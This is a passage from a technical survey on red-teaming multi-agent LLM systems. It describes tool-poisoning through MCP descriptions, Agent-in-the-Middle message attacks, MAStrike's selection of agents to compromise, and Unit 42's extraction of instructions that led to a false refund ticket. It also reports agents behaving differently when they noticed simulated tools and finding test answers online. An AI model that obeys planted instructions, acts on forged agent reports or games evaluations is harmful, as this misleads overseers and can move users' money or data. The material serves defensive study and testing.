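On the benchmark of 949 attacks, the average success rate across the five models was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting the agents separately therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The remaining 0.2% is only about nine of 4,745 attempts, but all nine used boundary laundering, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

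The researchers also repeated OMNI-LEAK with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL on each agent, and no attack succeeded. But they made only five attempts, and an attack that works 40% of the time would still fail all five about 8% of the time.

### The cost of a fixed plan

The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four agents manage industrial equipment.

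| Average change in tasks completed | All five models | GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on each agent, compared with no defence | −21.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL, compared with CaMeL on each agent | −3.2 points | −0.85 points |

In total, Multi-CaMeL lowered performance by about 25 points on average, and by about 14 for the two strongest models. Most of the loss came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but an agent with a fixed plan can only follow the branches it prepared. Sometimes an agent that could not find data for the requested period returned data for a different one, and the program above it continued anyway. Developers also have to document exactly what each tool returns, because the planner writes its program before it sees any results.

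The loss should be smaller for a process that is the same every time, such as the shop's five steps, and probably larger for a system like Anthropic's research team, whose lead agent reads the first findings before deciding what to investigate next.

Multi-CaMeL also has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved its guarantee only for systems in which each agent has one agent above it, and the program that tracks where data came from can miss some indirect influences. They tested Multi-CaMeL without any rules on where data may go, so planted text could still corrupt the content of a permitted message.

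A fixed plan also doesn't stop an attacker from choosing between its branches. If the shop's plan is to pay when an order is eligible and refuse when it isn't, a false statement in the order record could lead to a payment through the same sequence of agents the shop had approved. The eligibility check therefore has to rely on information that customers can't edit, such as the delivery date in the shop's own records.

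## Attacks through compromised agents, messages and tools

An attacker who plants text in an order note still needs an agent to follow it. Some red teams make the stronger assumption that the attacker already controls an agent, a channel between agents, or a tool, which lets them measure how much damage one compromised part does to the rest of the system. Their success rates apply only after a break-in, so the overall risk also depends on how hard the break-in would be.

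### How an attacker could gain control

Tools are the easiest target, because companies install tools that outsiders have written. An agent is a plausible target if another organisation runs it or if someone has tampered with its instructions. Channels are usually harder to reach, because encryption stops an eavesdropper on the network from changing messages. But some systems send messages through a gateway or broker that decrypts them, and Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that whoever controls this intermediary can read and alter every message.

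*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how the damage from an attack depends on which channel is attacked. In the simulation, customer-service agents decided on refunds, exchanges and warranty claims. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false but relevant information, and counted an attack as successful when a correct decision became wrong.

False messages from internal agents, such as the supervisor, did the most damage. They succeeded about 70% of the time when the agents formed a ring, but to send them, an attacker would have to intercept internal messages or take over an internal agent. Outsiders can more easily influence the customer-facing agent and the database agent, but false messages from these two succeeded only 5% to 18% of the time. The database agent was more dangerous than the customer-facing agent because the other agents treated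 its reports as facts and customers' claims as less reliable.

### Intercepting the messages to one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, introduced an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker controls only the messages that reach one victim agent, and knows the task but not how the system is organised. A language model reads these messages and writes instructions for the victim, whose replies then influence the other agents. He and colleagues tested four communication structures, with GPT-4o as the default model:

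- **Chain:** three agents, each passing its work to the next.
- **Tree:** four agents that discuss the task in pairs and report to two parent agents.
- **Complete:** three agents that can all message one another.
- **Random:** four agents, with new links between them for each task.

The attacker tried to change the answers to multiple-choice science questions, add an unwanted function to a program, or make the system refuse to help. The table gives success rates for systems built with AutoGen. Each range covers two sets of tasks, or four in the last column.

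| Structure | Changed science answers | Unwanted code | Refusal to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88–93% | 95–97% | 86–96% |
| Tree | 41–45% | 90–91% | 74–94% |
| Complete | 44–51% | 92–96% | 87–95% |
| Random | 41–52% | 77–83% | 66–89% |

On CAMEL, another framework, success ranged from 49% to 99%. Discussion between agents seems to have helped mainly on the science questions, where the other agents could notice a wrong answer. An extra function in a program is harder to notice because the program still works.

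However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The systems had different numbers of agents, and in the chain the last agent received its only message from the victim. An agent's position can also matter as much as the overall structure. When He and colleagues attacked the last speaker instead of the second in the complete structure, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3%. Attacking a parent instead of a child in the tree raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%.

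The researchers also tested the attack in a laboratory on two real open-source applications, MetaGPT and ChatDev, which divide programming work among agents with company roles. On MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, whichever agent it targeted. On ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases when it targeted the chief technology officer or programmer, but never when it targeted the chief executive or chief product officer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase of work, which probably left those two agents no way to put code into the product.

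### Why no structure is safest everywhere

In Li and colleagues' customer-service tests, attacks on a single channel succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents were arranged in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where all the agents could message one another. When identical agents debated a question they had all received, the attacks' success rate averaged at most 7%. The customer-service agents each held different facts, so a supervisor that received a false report often had nothing to compare it with.

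Other studies rank the structures differently. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often systems carried out harmful tasks. On a test of web-browsing agents, a star, in which one central agent talks to all the others, was the riskiest design at 31.0%, compared with 16.0% for a chain and 7.0% for a mesh. On a code-writing test, the chain was the riskiest at 42.5%, and the star was the safest of the three at 17.5%. When Lun and colleagues rebuilt Agent-in-the-Middle, its success rate on one set of questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8% across four structures in the same framework, with no consistent relationship to how densely the agents were connected.

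How a group decides often changes along with its structure. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) compares five structures. Mesh and fully connected groups vote, while stars, chains and cycles leave the final decision to one agent. A difference in results between a mesh and a chain could therefore come from the voting rather than the structure.

A developer would do better to ask whether the agent that receives a message has other evidence for it. The refund shop's payments agent has none, and adding agents elsewhere in the system would not change that.

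### Estimating which agents safety depends on

Xu, Chen and colleagues (*MASTRIKE*, 2026) built a red-teaming program that chooses which two agents to compromise. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members. They tested it on simulated systems for bank customer service, software engineering, and customer relationship management (CRM), which covers sales, invoices and refunds. In each system, two groups of agents check a request before a third group acts on it.

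The Shapley value of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where n is the number of agents and the sum covers every group C that doesn't include agent i. MAStrike defines v(C) as the attack success rate when the attacker has compromised the agents in C. To measure it, Xu and colleagues replaced those agents' outputs with coordinated false ones and let the other agents behave normally. The formula is equivalent to compromising the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one adds to the success rate.

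Suppose a system has two agents. Compromising A alone succeeds 10% of the time, B alone 20%, both 80%, and neither 0%. Then

φ_A = ½ × (0.10 − 0) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.35

φ_B = ½ × (0.20 − 0) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.45.

The values add up to 0.80, the success rate for compromising both agents. A red team that tested the agents one at a time would have seen success rates of only 10% and 20%, and might have concluded that neither agent mattered much.

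MAStrike also scores how well each pair of agents works together. With two agents, this score is 0.80 − 0.10 − 0.20 + 0 = 0.50. It then picks the group with the highest total of individual values and pair scores. Here the total is 1.30, which is useful for ranking groups but is not a success rate.

The number of groups doubles with each added agent. Bank customer service had six agents that the attacker could compromise, so the researchers could test all 64 groups. For the two larger systems, they estimated the values from a sample of groups. For each new task, MAStrike averages the values from earlier tasks, giving more weight to tasks similar to the new one.

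Most agents had values near zero, and the important ones varied by task. The agent that retrieved transactions mattered for payments but little for other requests. Two important agents could also add little to each other's effect, as the data engineer and the reliability engineer did in a software task involving a leak of personal data.

### How MAStrike compares with simpler attacks

Xu and colleagues compared MAStrike with four earlier methods, which mostly choose which agents to compromise by rules of thumb, such as going by the agents' job descriptions. Each method could compromise two agents, but never the one with the tool that would do the harm. An attack succeeded if the system used that tool for the attacker's purpose.

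| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAStrike | 55.6% | 51.0% | 61.8% |
| AutoTransform (rewritten agent profiles) | 1.0% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| TAMAS (handwritten additions) | 2.3% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| GCA (templates for colluding agents) | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers developed MAStrike's attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them unchanged on the other two models, so attacks designed for those models might have worked better. Depending on the type of attack, success rates on Opus 4.7 were 60% to 95% in banking, 73% to 77% in software, and 25% to 35% in CRM. The low CRM rates may partly reflect the system's incompetence, because it also completed few of the legitimate deal and payment tasks.

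The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right agents, because MAStrike also writes the manipulations for both agents together and revises them after a failure. Most of the other methods do neither. A fairer test of the Shapley values would use MAStrike's manipulations on randomly chosen pairs of agents.

Despite its 0% success rates elsewhere, Agent-in-the-Middle still works on some systems with more recent models than GPT-4o. When Lun and colleagues rebuilt the attack, it succeeded in 90% to 100% of programming tasks on MetaGPT with Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, their attacker could rewrite messages directly, and MetaGPT had no agents assigned to block dangerous actions.

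MAStrike needed an average of 1.48 runs of the bank system per attack, compared with 2.94 for Agent-in-the-Middle. These averages exclude the runs needed to estimate the Shapley values. With 64 groups and 80 sample tasks, that estimation could take 5,120 runs for each domain.

### Two false reports against a correct warning

In one bank case, the attacker asked the system to reset a customer's online password to one the attacker had chosen. The request came from an unfamiliar device and an unusual internet address. The attacker had compromised the agent that verified identity and the one that assessed the device, and both reported no problems. A third agent, which reviewed account activity, correctly warned of a risky recovery attempt. The system treated the other two reports as sufficient and reset the password.

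A similar attack produced a $192,000 refund in the CRM system, although the records showed only $153,600 in earlier payments. An agent that was working normally issued the refund after one compromised agent reported that the customer was eligible for the full amount and another reported that the refund needed no further approval.

Xu and colleagues gave each agent only the tools for its role, so neither compromised agent in the bank case could reset a password. The attack still succeeded because the account-access agent could reset passwords and acted on the compromised agents' reports.

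The bank could let any unresolved warning block a password reset. This would have stopped the attack, but it would also let an attacker with one compromised agent block every legitimate reset. Sending disputed cases to a person would avoid both problems, but it would take some staff time.

### Poisoned tools

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools with a description of each. The application that runs the agent, called the client, puts these descriptions into the model's context. In a tool-poisoning attack, a description contains hidden instructions, which the agent can follow without using the poisoned tool. In the refund shop, hidden instructions in the description of a new postage tool could cause the payments agent to send refunds to the wrong account.

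Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, built a test from 45 live MCP servers with 353 real tools. In each of the 1,348 cases they wrote, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the agent an ordinary request. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called one of the legitimate tools to do the harmful action, but they did not measure actual damage.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3% of cases. The success rates may understate how easily the descriptions misled agents, because the benchmark counted an attack as failed if the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of the failures.

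The most successful attacks changed a value in a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. They worked 46.7% of the time on average. A reference path that lists only tool names would miss these attacks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested (from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest), which supports this conclusion. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker, because the rate did not rise consistently with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6% from the smallest model to the largest.

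Newer models have only partly solved the problem. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested a related standard for tools on web pages, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For one attack that relied on a description's wording, average success fell from 35% on the older models to 17% on the newer ones, and for another it stayed at 36%. Attacks on the way tools register still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

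### Poisoned tools in released products

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven released clients in November 2025. They connected each one to a malicious server on their own computers and tried four kinds of tool poisoning. Of the 28 combinations, 16 were safe, seven were partly safe, and five let the attack succeed completely. Four of the five were on Cursor, a programming tool, and the fifth was on Cline.

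Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before passing them to the model, so some of the safe results depended on the model refusing. Huang and colleagues argue that the client matters more than the model, but their evidence is limited because the clients did not all use the same model and each combination received a verdict instead of a success rate.

Criminals have also used malicious tools against real users. In September 2025, the email company Postmark warned of a fake package that used its name. The publisher released 15 harmless versions, then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) reports that researchers described it as the first malicious MCP server found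 in use. Because the tool's own code stole the emails, checking its description or using a more careful model would not have prevented the theft.

### What the defences achieve and what they cost

Signing messages lets the receiver confirm who sent them and that nobody has changed them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that this prevents impersonation but doesn't stop a compromised agent from sending false messages with a valid signature. *SMSR* (2026) measured the effect of signing entries in an agent's memory. Signing blocked every unsigned false entry but gave no protection against signed ones, which needed a second defence.

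Lun and colleagues' alternative, MIRROR, doesn't require managing secret keys. It sends a message over five routes, three carrying the full text and two carrying only a short fingerprint, and the receiver accepts the version that most routes agree on. An attacker must control at least three routes to succeed. This guarantee no longer holds if one provider runs most of the routes. The researchers ran all five on the same underlying system, so they tested the mechanism but not whether real routes would be independent.

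Least privilege limits each agent to the tools it needs. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AttestMCP, which fixes a table of permitted tools and arguments before the agent reads any untrusted data, much as ControlValve fixes the permitted calls between agents. This would stop a poisoned description from adding a forbidden call, but the MAStrike cases show that an attacker can still misuse a permitted one.

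Independent checks examine the claims in a message. Li and colleagues used a small language model to test whether a message agreed with the receiver's other evidence. They also used the system's layout and trial runs without attacks to rank the channels by importance, so that a company could check only the most important ones. *MAS-Shield* (2025) likewise concentrates its checks on critical agents, and reports that systems recovered from 92.5% of attacks while using less than 30% of the resources that earlier methods needed for auditing.

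| Defence | Attack | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | Altered messages on fewer than half of the routes | 0% success | No extra tokens, but several copies of each message |
| Language model that checks messages (Lun and colleagues) | Altered messages | At most 0.4% success on AutoGen and CAMEL | 35 times the tokens on MetaGPT; up to 44.2% of good outputs blocked |
| Signed memory (SMSR) | Unsigned false entries | 0% success | No protection against signed false entries |
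| Signed memory with a second defence (SMSR) | Signed false entries | 37.8% success, down from at least 93% | More than a third still succeed |
| Evidence check on all channels (Li and colleagues) | False information on one channel | 34.0% of attacks prevented | 90.9% accuracy on ordinary tasks |
| Evidence check on the top 20% of channels (Li and colleagues) | False information on one channel | 32.2% of attacks prevented | 93.3% accuracy on ordinary tasks |

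The results in the table come from laboratory systems, and no two of these studies used the same attacks. MIRROR's zero follows from its design as long as most routes are honest, so it is less impressive than it looks. The evidence checks had a harder task because they had to recognise false content.

Checking a fifth of the channels was almost as effective as checking all of them, but Li and colleagues found that always checking the same ones is easy to exploit. An attacker who knew which two channels had protection and could corrupt three others succeeded 58.3% of the time. Choosing the two at random from the four most important channels before each run reduced the success rate to 47.8%.

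Detectors based on the message graph treat agents as points and the channels between them as links, and look for agents that behave abnormally. The graph's shape alone gives little warning of where an attack would do damage. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 20% of channels ranked highest by graph shape accounted for 24.9% of successful attacks, compared with 22.0% for a random 20% and 42.9% when the ranking also used trial runs. *SAIGuard* (2026) points out that most detectors isolate a compromised agent only after it has produced output. By then, the shop's payments agent may already have sent the refund.

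## Running and scoring a red-team exercise on a coordinated system

Published attack success rates vary so much with a system's design that a company has to test its own system. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a manual for such tests, the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). It tells red teams to examine whole workflows and the dependencies between agents as well as single models. An online summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists 12 threat categories and four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting). One category covers orchestration, including workers' replies that corrupt the orchestrator's memory. Another covers the "blast radius", or how far damage spreads from one compromised agent. The guide doesn't cover threat modelling, so a team must first work out which attacks matter for its system.

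### Permission, scope and inventory

An exercise starts with the owner's permission and a statement of what the red team may attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, avoided most permission problems by attacking its own agents. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes its tests of an application it ran in its own accounts on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building agents. Unit 42 limited the tests to the agents' logic and connections to other software, and discussed the findings with Amazon's security team.

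Most companies don't own every part of their systems. If the refund shop rents its model from one firm and its payment service from another, its own permission doesn't cover attacks on either. The scope should also name the results that the shop could never accept, such as a refund to someone who never paid for the order. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends listing failures that a company must fix however well the system does overall.

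The red team then lists the agents, tools, memory and permissions. The shop's list might begin like this:

| Agent | What it reads | What it can change | Whose word it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Orders, customers' notes, returns policy | Nothing | The orchestrator's |
| Orchestrator | Customers' messages, workers' reports | The plan, and who acts next | The records agent's |
| Payments agent | The orchestrator's requests | Customers' balances | The orchestrator's |

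Read from top to bottom, the table gives a route from a customer's note to a payment.

Unit 42 used a public sample application from Amazon for managing energy use. It has an orchestrator, which Bedrock calls a supervisor, and three workers that forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak loads. Bedrock offers a mode in which a router sends simple requests straight to a worker and passes only complicated ones to the supervisor. An inventory should include such shortcuts, because requests that take them skip any check that only the supervisor makes.

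### Choosing an attacker

Unit 42's attacker was a legitimate user with access to the application's chat window. The shop might worry more about a stranger who can only write a note on an order, or about a supplier whose tool has hidden instructions. Each attacker needs its own test, because the shop can learn little about one attacker from another's success rate.

The red team must also decide how much effort the attacker makes, because this can greatly change the success rate. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks that CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, written for this model, succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed the new attacks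 on some of the tasks and measured them on others, so they weren't simply fitted to the test. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that the team hadn't used for development.

A red team with little time can start with attacks that have beaten strong models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, while those that beat weaker models seldom worked on more robust ones.

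### Harmless stand-ins and a complete log

Testers have to prove that an attack would have caused damage without causing any themselves. Triedman and colleagues used a mark in a file for this, and CAISI gave its agent an isolated computer to stand in for the user's. The shop could use a payment tool that records each refund but moves no money.

Agents may behave differently if they notice that the tools are simulated. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in tests that government institutes from nine jurisdictions ran with simulated tools. One agent invented an identity and submitted an application for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against doing the same in reality. In the English tests alone, the two models showed such awareness at least seven times. Some simulated tools also worked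 badly. One for searching GitHub, a site that hosts code, didn't accept GitHub's usual search commands, which the agents kept trying to use.

The red team also needs a log of every step that records which agent acted, what message it received and from whom, the tool it used, the arguments and the result. The log is needed because final answers can mislead even when nobody is attacking. When CAISI read the transcripts of its own hacking tests, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 had. If CAISI had scored only the outcomes, it would have counted these cases as evidence of hacking skill.

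### The attack on the Bedrock application

Unit 42's attack had four stages:

1. Find out whether requests go through a router or straight to the supervisor.
2. Find out which workers exist and what they do.
3. Get an instruction to a chosen worker without the supervisor changing it.
4. Make the worker act on the instruction.

The researchers got the solar panel agent to paraphrase its own instructions and the peak-load agent to list its tools, with the inputs and outputs of each. Finally, they got the solar panel agent to file a false support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker. The supervisor had standing instructions not to reveal information about its tools and workers, but the researchers learned enough by asking it indirect questions to continue.

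According to the tool log, the ticket tool ran with exactly the attacker's text, which proves that the agent filed the ticket. The log can't show whether anyone would have paid, which in a real company would depend on who handles the tickets and what they check.

Two of Bedrock's safeguards were off during these tests: a Guardrail that filters inputs and outputs for prompt attacks, and a pre-processing step that classifies a user's request before the agents begin work. When Unit 42 turned on the Guardrail, it stopped all the attacks. Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, so the tests show the risk of running applications without the available protection.

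Unit 42 gives no success rates and doesn't report trying to write new attacks against the Guardrail. Given CAISI's jump from 11% to 81%, the shop shouldn't assume a filter that stops last month's attacks will stop the next ones.

### Scoring what the agents did

The Bedrock results include two disclosures in text and one action. A red team should count disclosures and actions separately, because a payments agent might refuse in its reply after the tool has already run. For an attack whose goal is a payment, only the payment tool's record should count as evidence of success.

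A simple success rate, however, hides how close the other attempts came. Suppose the red team plants a false claim in 100 order notes and follows each attempt through the log:

| Stage reached | Attempts | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent reads the note | 100 | – |
| Records agent repeats the false claim | 60 | 60% |
| Orchestrator drops the eligibility check | 20 | 33% |
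| Orchestrator asks for a payment | 5 | 25% |
| Test payment tool records a refund | 2 | 40% |

The attack success rate is 2%. But in 20 attempts, the orchestrator had already dropped the check meant to protect the shop. If a new version of the orchestrator asked for a payment in all 20, and the payments agent behaved as before, the success rate would rise to 8%.

Some attempts fail only because the agent is incompetent. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the Korean and Singaporean institutes handled this when they jointly tested whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work. They set separate conditions for correctness and safety. If an agent never sent the email that might have contained private data, they marked the safety condition "NA" instead of a pass.

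In Korea's runs, 82% of the weakest model's safety conditions were NA, and it met about 60% of the rest. Counting the NAs as passes would have raised its score to about 93%. The strongest model would have scored only about 83% by the same method, so the weakest model would have looked the safest.

The score sheet also needs to measure how well the system does its normal work. The OMNI-LEAK attack rarely stole data but caused many wrong answers to ordinary questions. Defences can do similar damage by blocking honest requests. In Seah and colleagues' tests, an agent that refused the user's harmless request failed even if it also ignored the planted instruction. This rule stops an agent from passing by refusing everything, but it counts an unhelpful agent the same as a dangerous one. The shop would learn more by recording separately how often an agent refuses harmless requests and how often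 it follows planted instructions.

Averages over different goals can mislead too. CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. Stealing files succeeded less often than most of the others, but would do far more damage. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each goal separately.

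### Attacking each agent alone

To measure how coordination affects risk, the red team needs a baseline in which it attacks each agent on its own. It should keep the model, tools and permissions the same and make an equal number of attempts on each agent. When Naik and colleagues made such a comparison, the orchestrator raised the risk for some models and lowered it for others.

In the shop, the records agent can't make payments, so its success rate for that goal would always be zero when tested alone. For a more useful baseline, the red team could test each link by measuring how often the records agent repeats a false claim, and how often the payments agent pays when the request comes from a customer instead of the orchestrator. If the payments agent refuses the customer but pays when the orchestrator relays the same request, the fault lies in how much it trusts the orchestrator, and using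 a stronger model for the records agent wouldn't fix that.

### How many attempts are enough

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker needs only one success, so the formula for pass@k applies. With the shop's 2% success rate and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

A clean result is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a red team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 100 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

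(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295.

If a red team makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 attempts without a success.

Real attempts are rarely independent or equally likely to succeed. CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, almost all would have succeeded at least once. Some must have had a much lower chance than others, so repeating them helped less than the formula predicts.

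Attackers can also learn from their failures, so the formula underestimates the risk to the defender. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month-long public challenge with 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, of which just over 60,000 (about 3.3%) succeeded. When the organisers used these data to build a benchmark, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every agent they tested. The average success rate therefore understated what the best attacks could do, and the 3% limit from 100 failures applies only to attacks of the kind the red team tried.

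The right number of attempts depends on how rare the event is. In the hacking part of the nine-jurisdiction exercise, the institutes gave agents ten attempts at each task and found that uncertainty about the success rate fell little after the fifth. Five attempts would be far too few for the shop, because an attack that works 2% of the time has about a 90% chance of failing all five times.

### Repair and retest

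The stage table helps the shop decide what to repair. The shop could make the payment tool reject any refund without a recorded eligibility check. This would stop attacks that depend on skipping the check, even if they had misled the records agent or orchestrator. Singapore AISI similarly suggests testing components separately to learn, for example, whether private data escapes through a tool or in the final answer.

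The shop then repeats the successful attacks, but a few failed attempts don't prove that a repair worked. If the repair did nothing and the success rate were still 2%, 50 attempts would all fail about 36% of the time. The shop would need 149 failures in a row to rule out a 2% rate at 95% confidence. For a repair in ordinary software, such as the rejected refund, the shop can also test the rule directly by sending the tool a request that violates the rule.

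The retest should also include new attacks written with knowledge of the repair, and ordinary refunds to check that honest customers still get paid. Singapore AISI recommends keeping the tests as a regression set, which the company reruns when something changes. A new model, tool or worker can reopen an attack path that the company closed after an earlier exercise.

### What testing tools can observe

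Software can run most of these attempts automatically, but many tools record too little to score them. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, sends large numbers of attack prompts to a model, adapts them to the replies and grades the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) compares the toolkit with the requirements in the Alliance's own guide. PyRIT did well at sending prompts, holding long conversations and keeping records. But it doesn't natively run agents or tools, and it can't observe whether a tool ran. The Alliance lists testing coordination between agents as "Not Supported", because PyRIT attacks one target at a time.

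The Alliance rates PyRIT's support for testing agents through prompts at 80% and for checking a whole system's behaviour at 40%. These are rough ratings, not measured detection rates. Even the 80% can mislead, because in a PyRIT test of stolen permissions, the roles and permissions exist only in the prompts. The test measures what a model writes when told that its role has changed, not whether the shop's access controls would stop the payment.

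Dreadnode's *Multi-Agent Red Teaming*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes ATLAS, a method for attacking groups of agents. By the company's account, ATLAS first probes how a system defends itself, then chooses where to attack: the first agent, the output of a tool, or a message between agents. If an agent agrees to a harmful request but no tool runs, ATLAS tries again through a message to another agent. A run counts as a success only if an agent, including one further down the chain, actually used a dangerous tool. For some tools ATLAS also checks the arguments, so an email counts only if it goes outside the organisation.

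| Tool | What it tests | What it can observe | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | One model or application at a time | Prompts and replies | Tool calls and messages between agents |
| Moonshot, as Singapore used it in the joint exercise | One agent with simulated tools | Reasoning, tool calls, results and final reply | Effects on other agents |
| ATLAS, by Dreadnode's account | A group of agents | Replies and tool calls that the system reports | Calls that the system leaves out |

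Dreadnode's documentation gives no measured results, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses ATLAS finds. The default rules would also suit the shop badly, because they count any transfer to an account outside the organisation as an attack, and that includes every legitimate refund. The shop would have to write its own rule, which Dreadnode allows. For example, the rule could count any payment for an order that no agent had checked.

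A company that already uses PyRIT could keep using it to write and send the attacks, then score them itself from its own tool logs. Connecting PyRIT to those logs would take some engineering.

### Automated testers need protection too

A tool that attacks agents often contains agents of its own, with access to passwords and permission to run programs. Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, examined 12 open-source systems that use language models to test computers for weaknesses. In their study, the computer under test belonged to an attacker who wanted to take over the system testing it.

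In 10 of the 12 systems, the attacker could go on to compromise the machine of the person running the test. Three had no isolation. In several others, the part that ran commands shared files or a network with the part that issued them, so an attacker who controlled the first could reach the second.

The researchers also ran 180 trials, combining ten of the systems with six models and three hostile targets. The tester ran the attacker's program in 97.8% of them. In the other four, the model refused to start the security test, so no model that began the work recognised the danger. For these trials, the researchers rebuilt the systems' prompts and main tools in common software, so the 97.8% measures how easily the models were deceived. The finding about 10 of the 12 comes from a separate examination of the systems' designs.

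Pasquini and colleagues recommend assuming the model will behave maliciously and limiting what it can reach. The shop is less likely to face a hostile target when it tests its own agents, but those agents may read outside content an attacker controls. It should run the tester on a separate machine that it wipes afterwards, with temporary passwords and no route to the real payment system. The isolation also has to protect everyone else from the tester, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

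### What joint government tests found

Government institutes have run some of the most open tests of how to measure agents' safety. They work together through a network founded in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Seah and colleagues' report covers the network's third joint exercise, its first on agents. In the part on fraud and data leaks, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks came from a malicious user, some contained planted instructions, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. The average pass rates were about 46% and 23%.

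The institutes present these rates as less important than the problems they met in measuring them:

- **Small samples.** Each model attempted each task once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 46% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between languages mean little.
- **Unrealistic attacks.** Agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as ordinary text, without treating it as something to obey. This counted as resistance, but a more realistic attack might have succeeded.
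- **Unclear rules.** Annotators disagreed about whether some tasks were harmful at all, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.
- **Lenient judges.** Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for partial compliance, but some judges passed it.

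Korea and Singapore tried to fix several of these problems in their later test of data leaks. They used more realistic tools and data, wrote 5 to 15 specific conditions for each task, and ran every scenario ten times per model. The judge still disagreed with people on 18% of safety scores in both countries, but only 6% to 7% of correctness scores.

The two institutes ran the same 11 scenarios on the same three models, for 660 runs in total. The table gives the share of runs that met every correctness and safety condition.

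| Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| B (larger, open) | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| C (smaller, open) | 2.1% | 0% |

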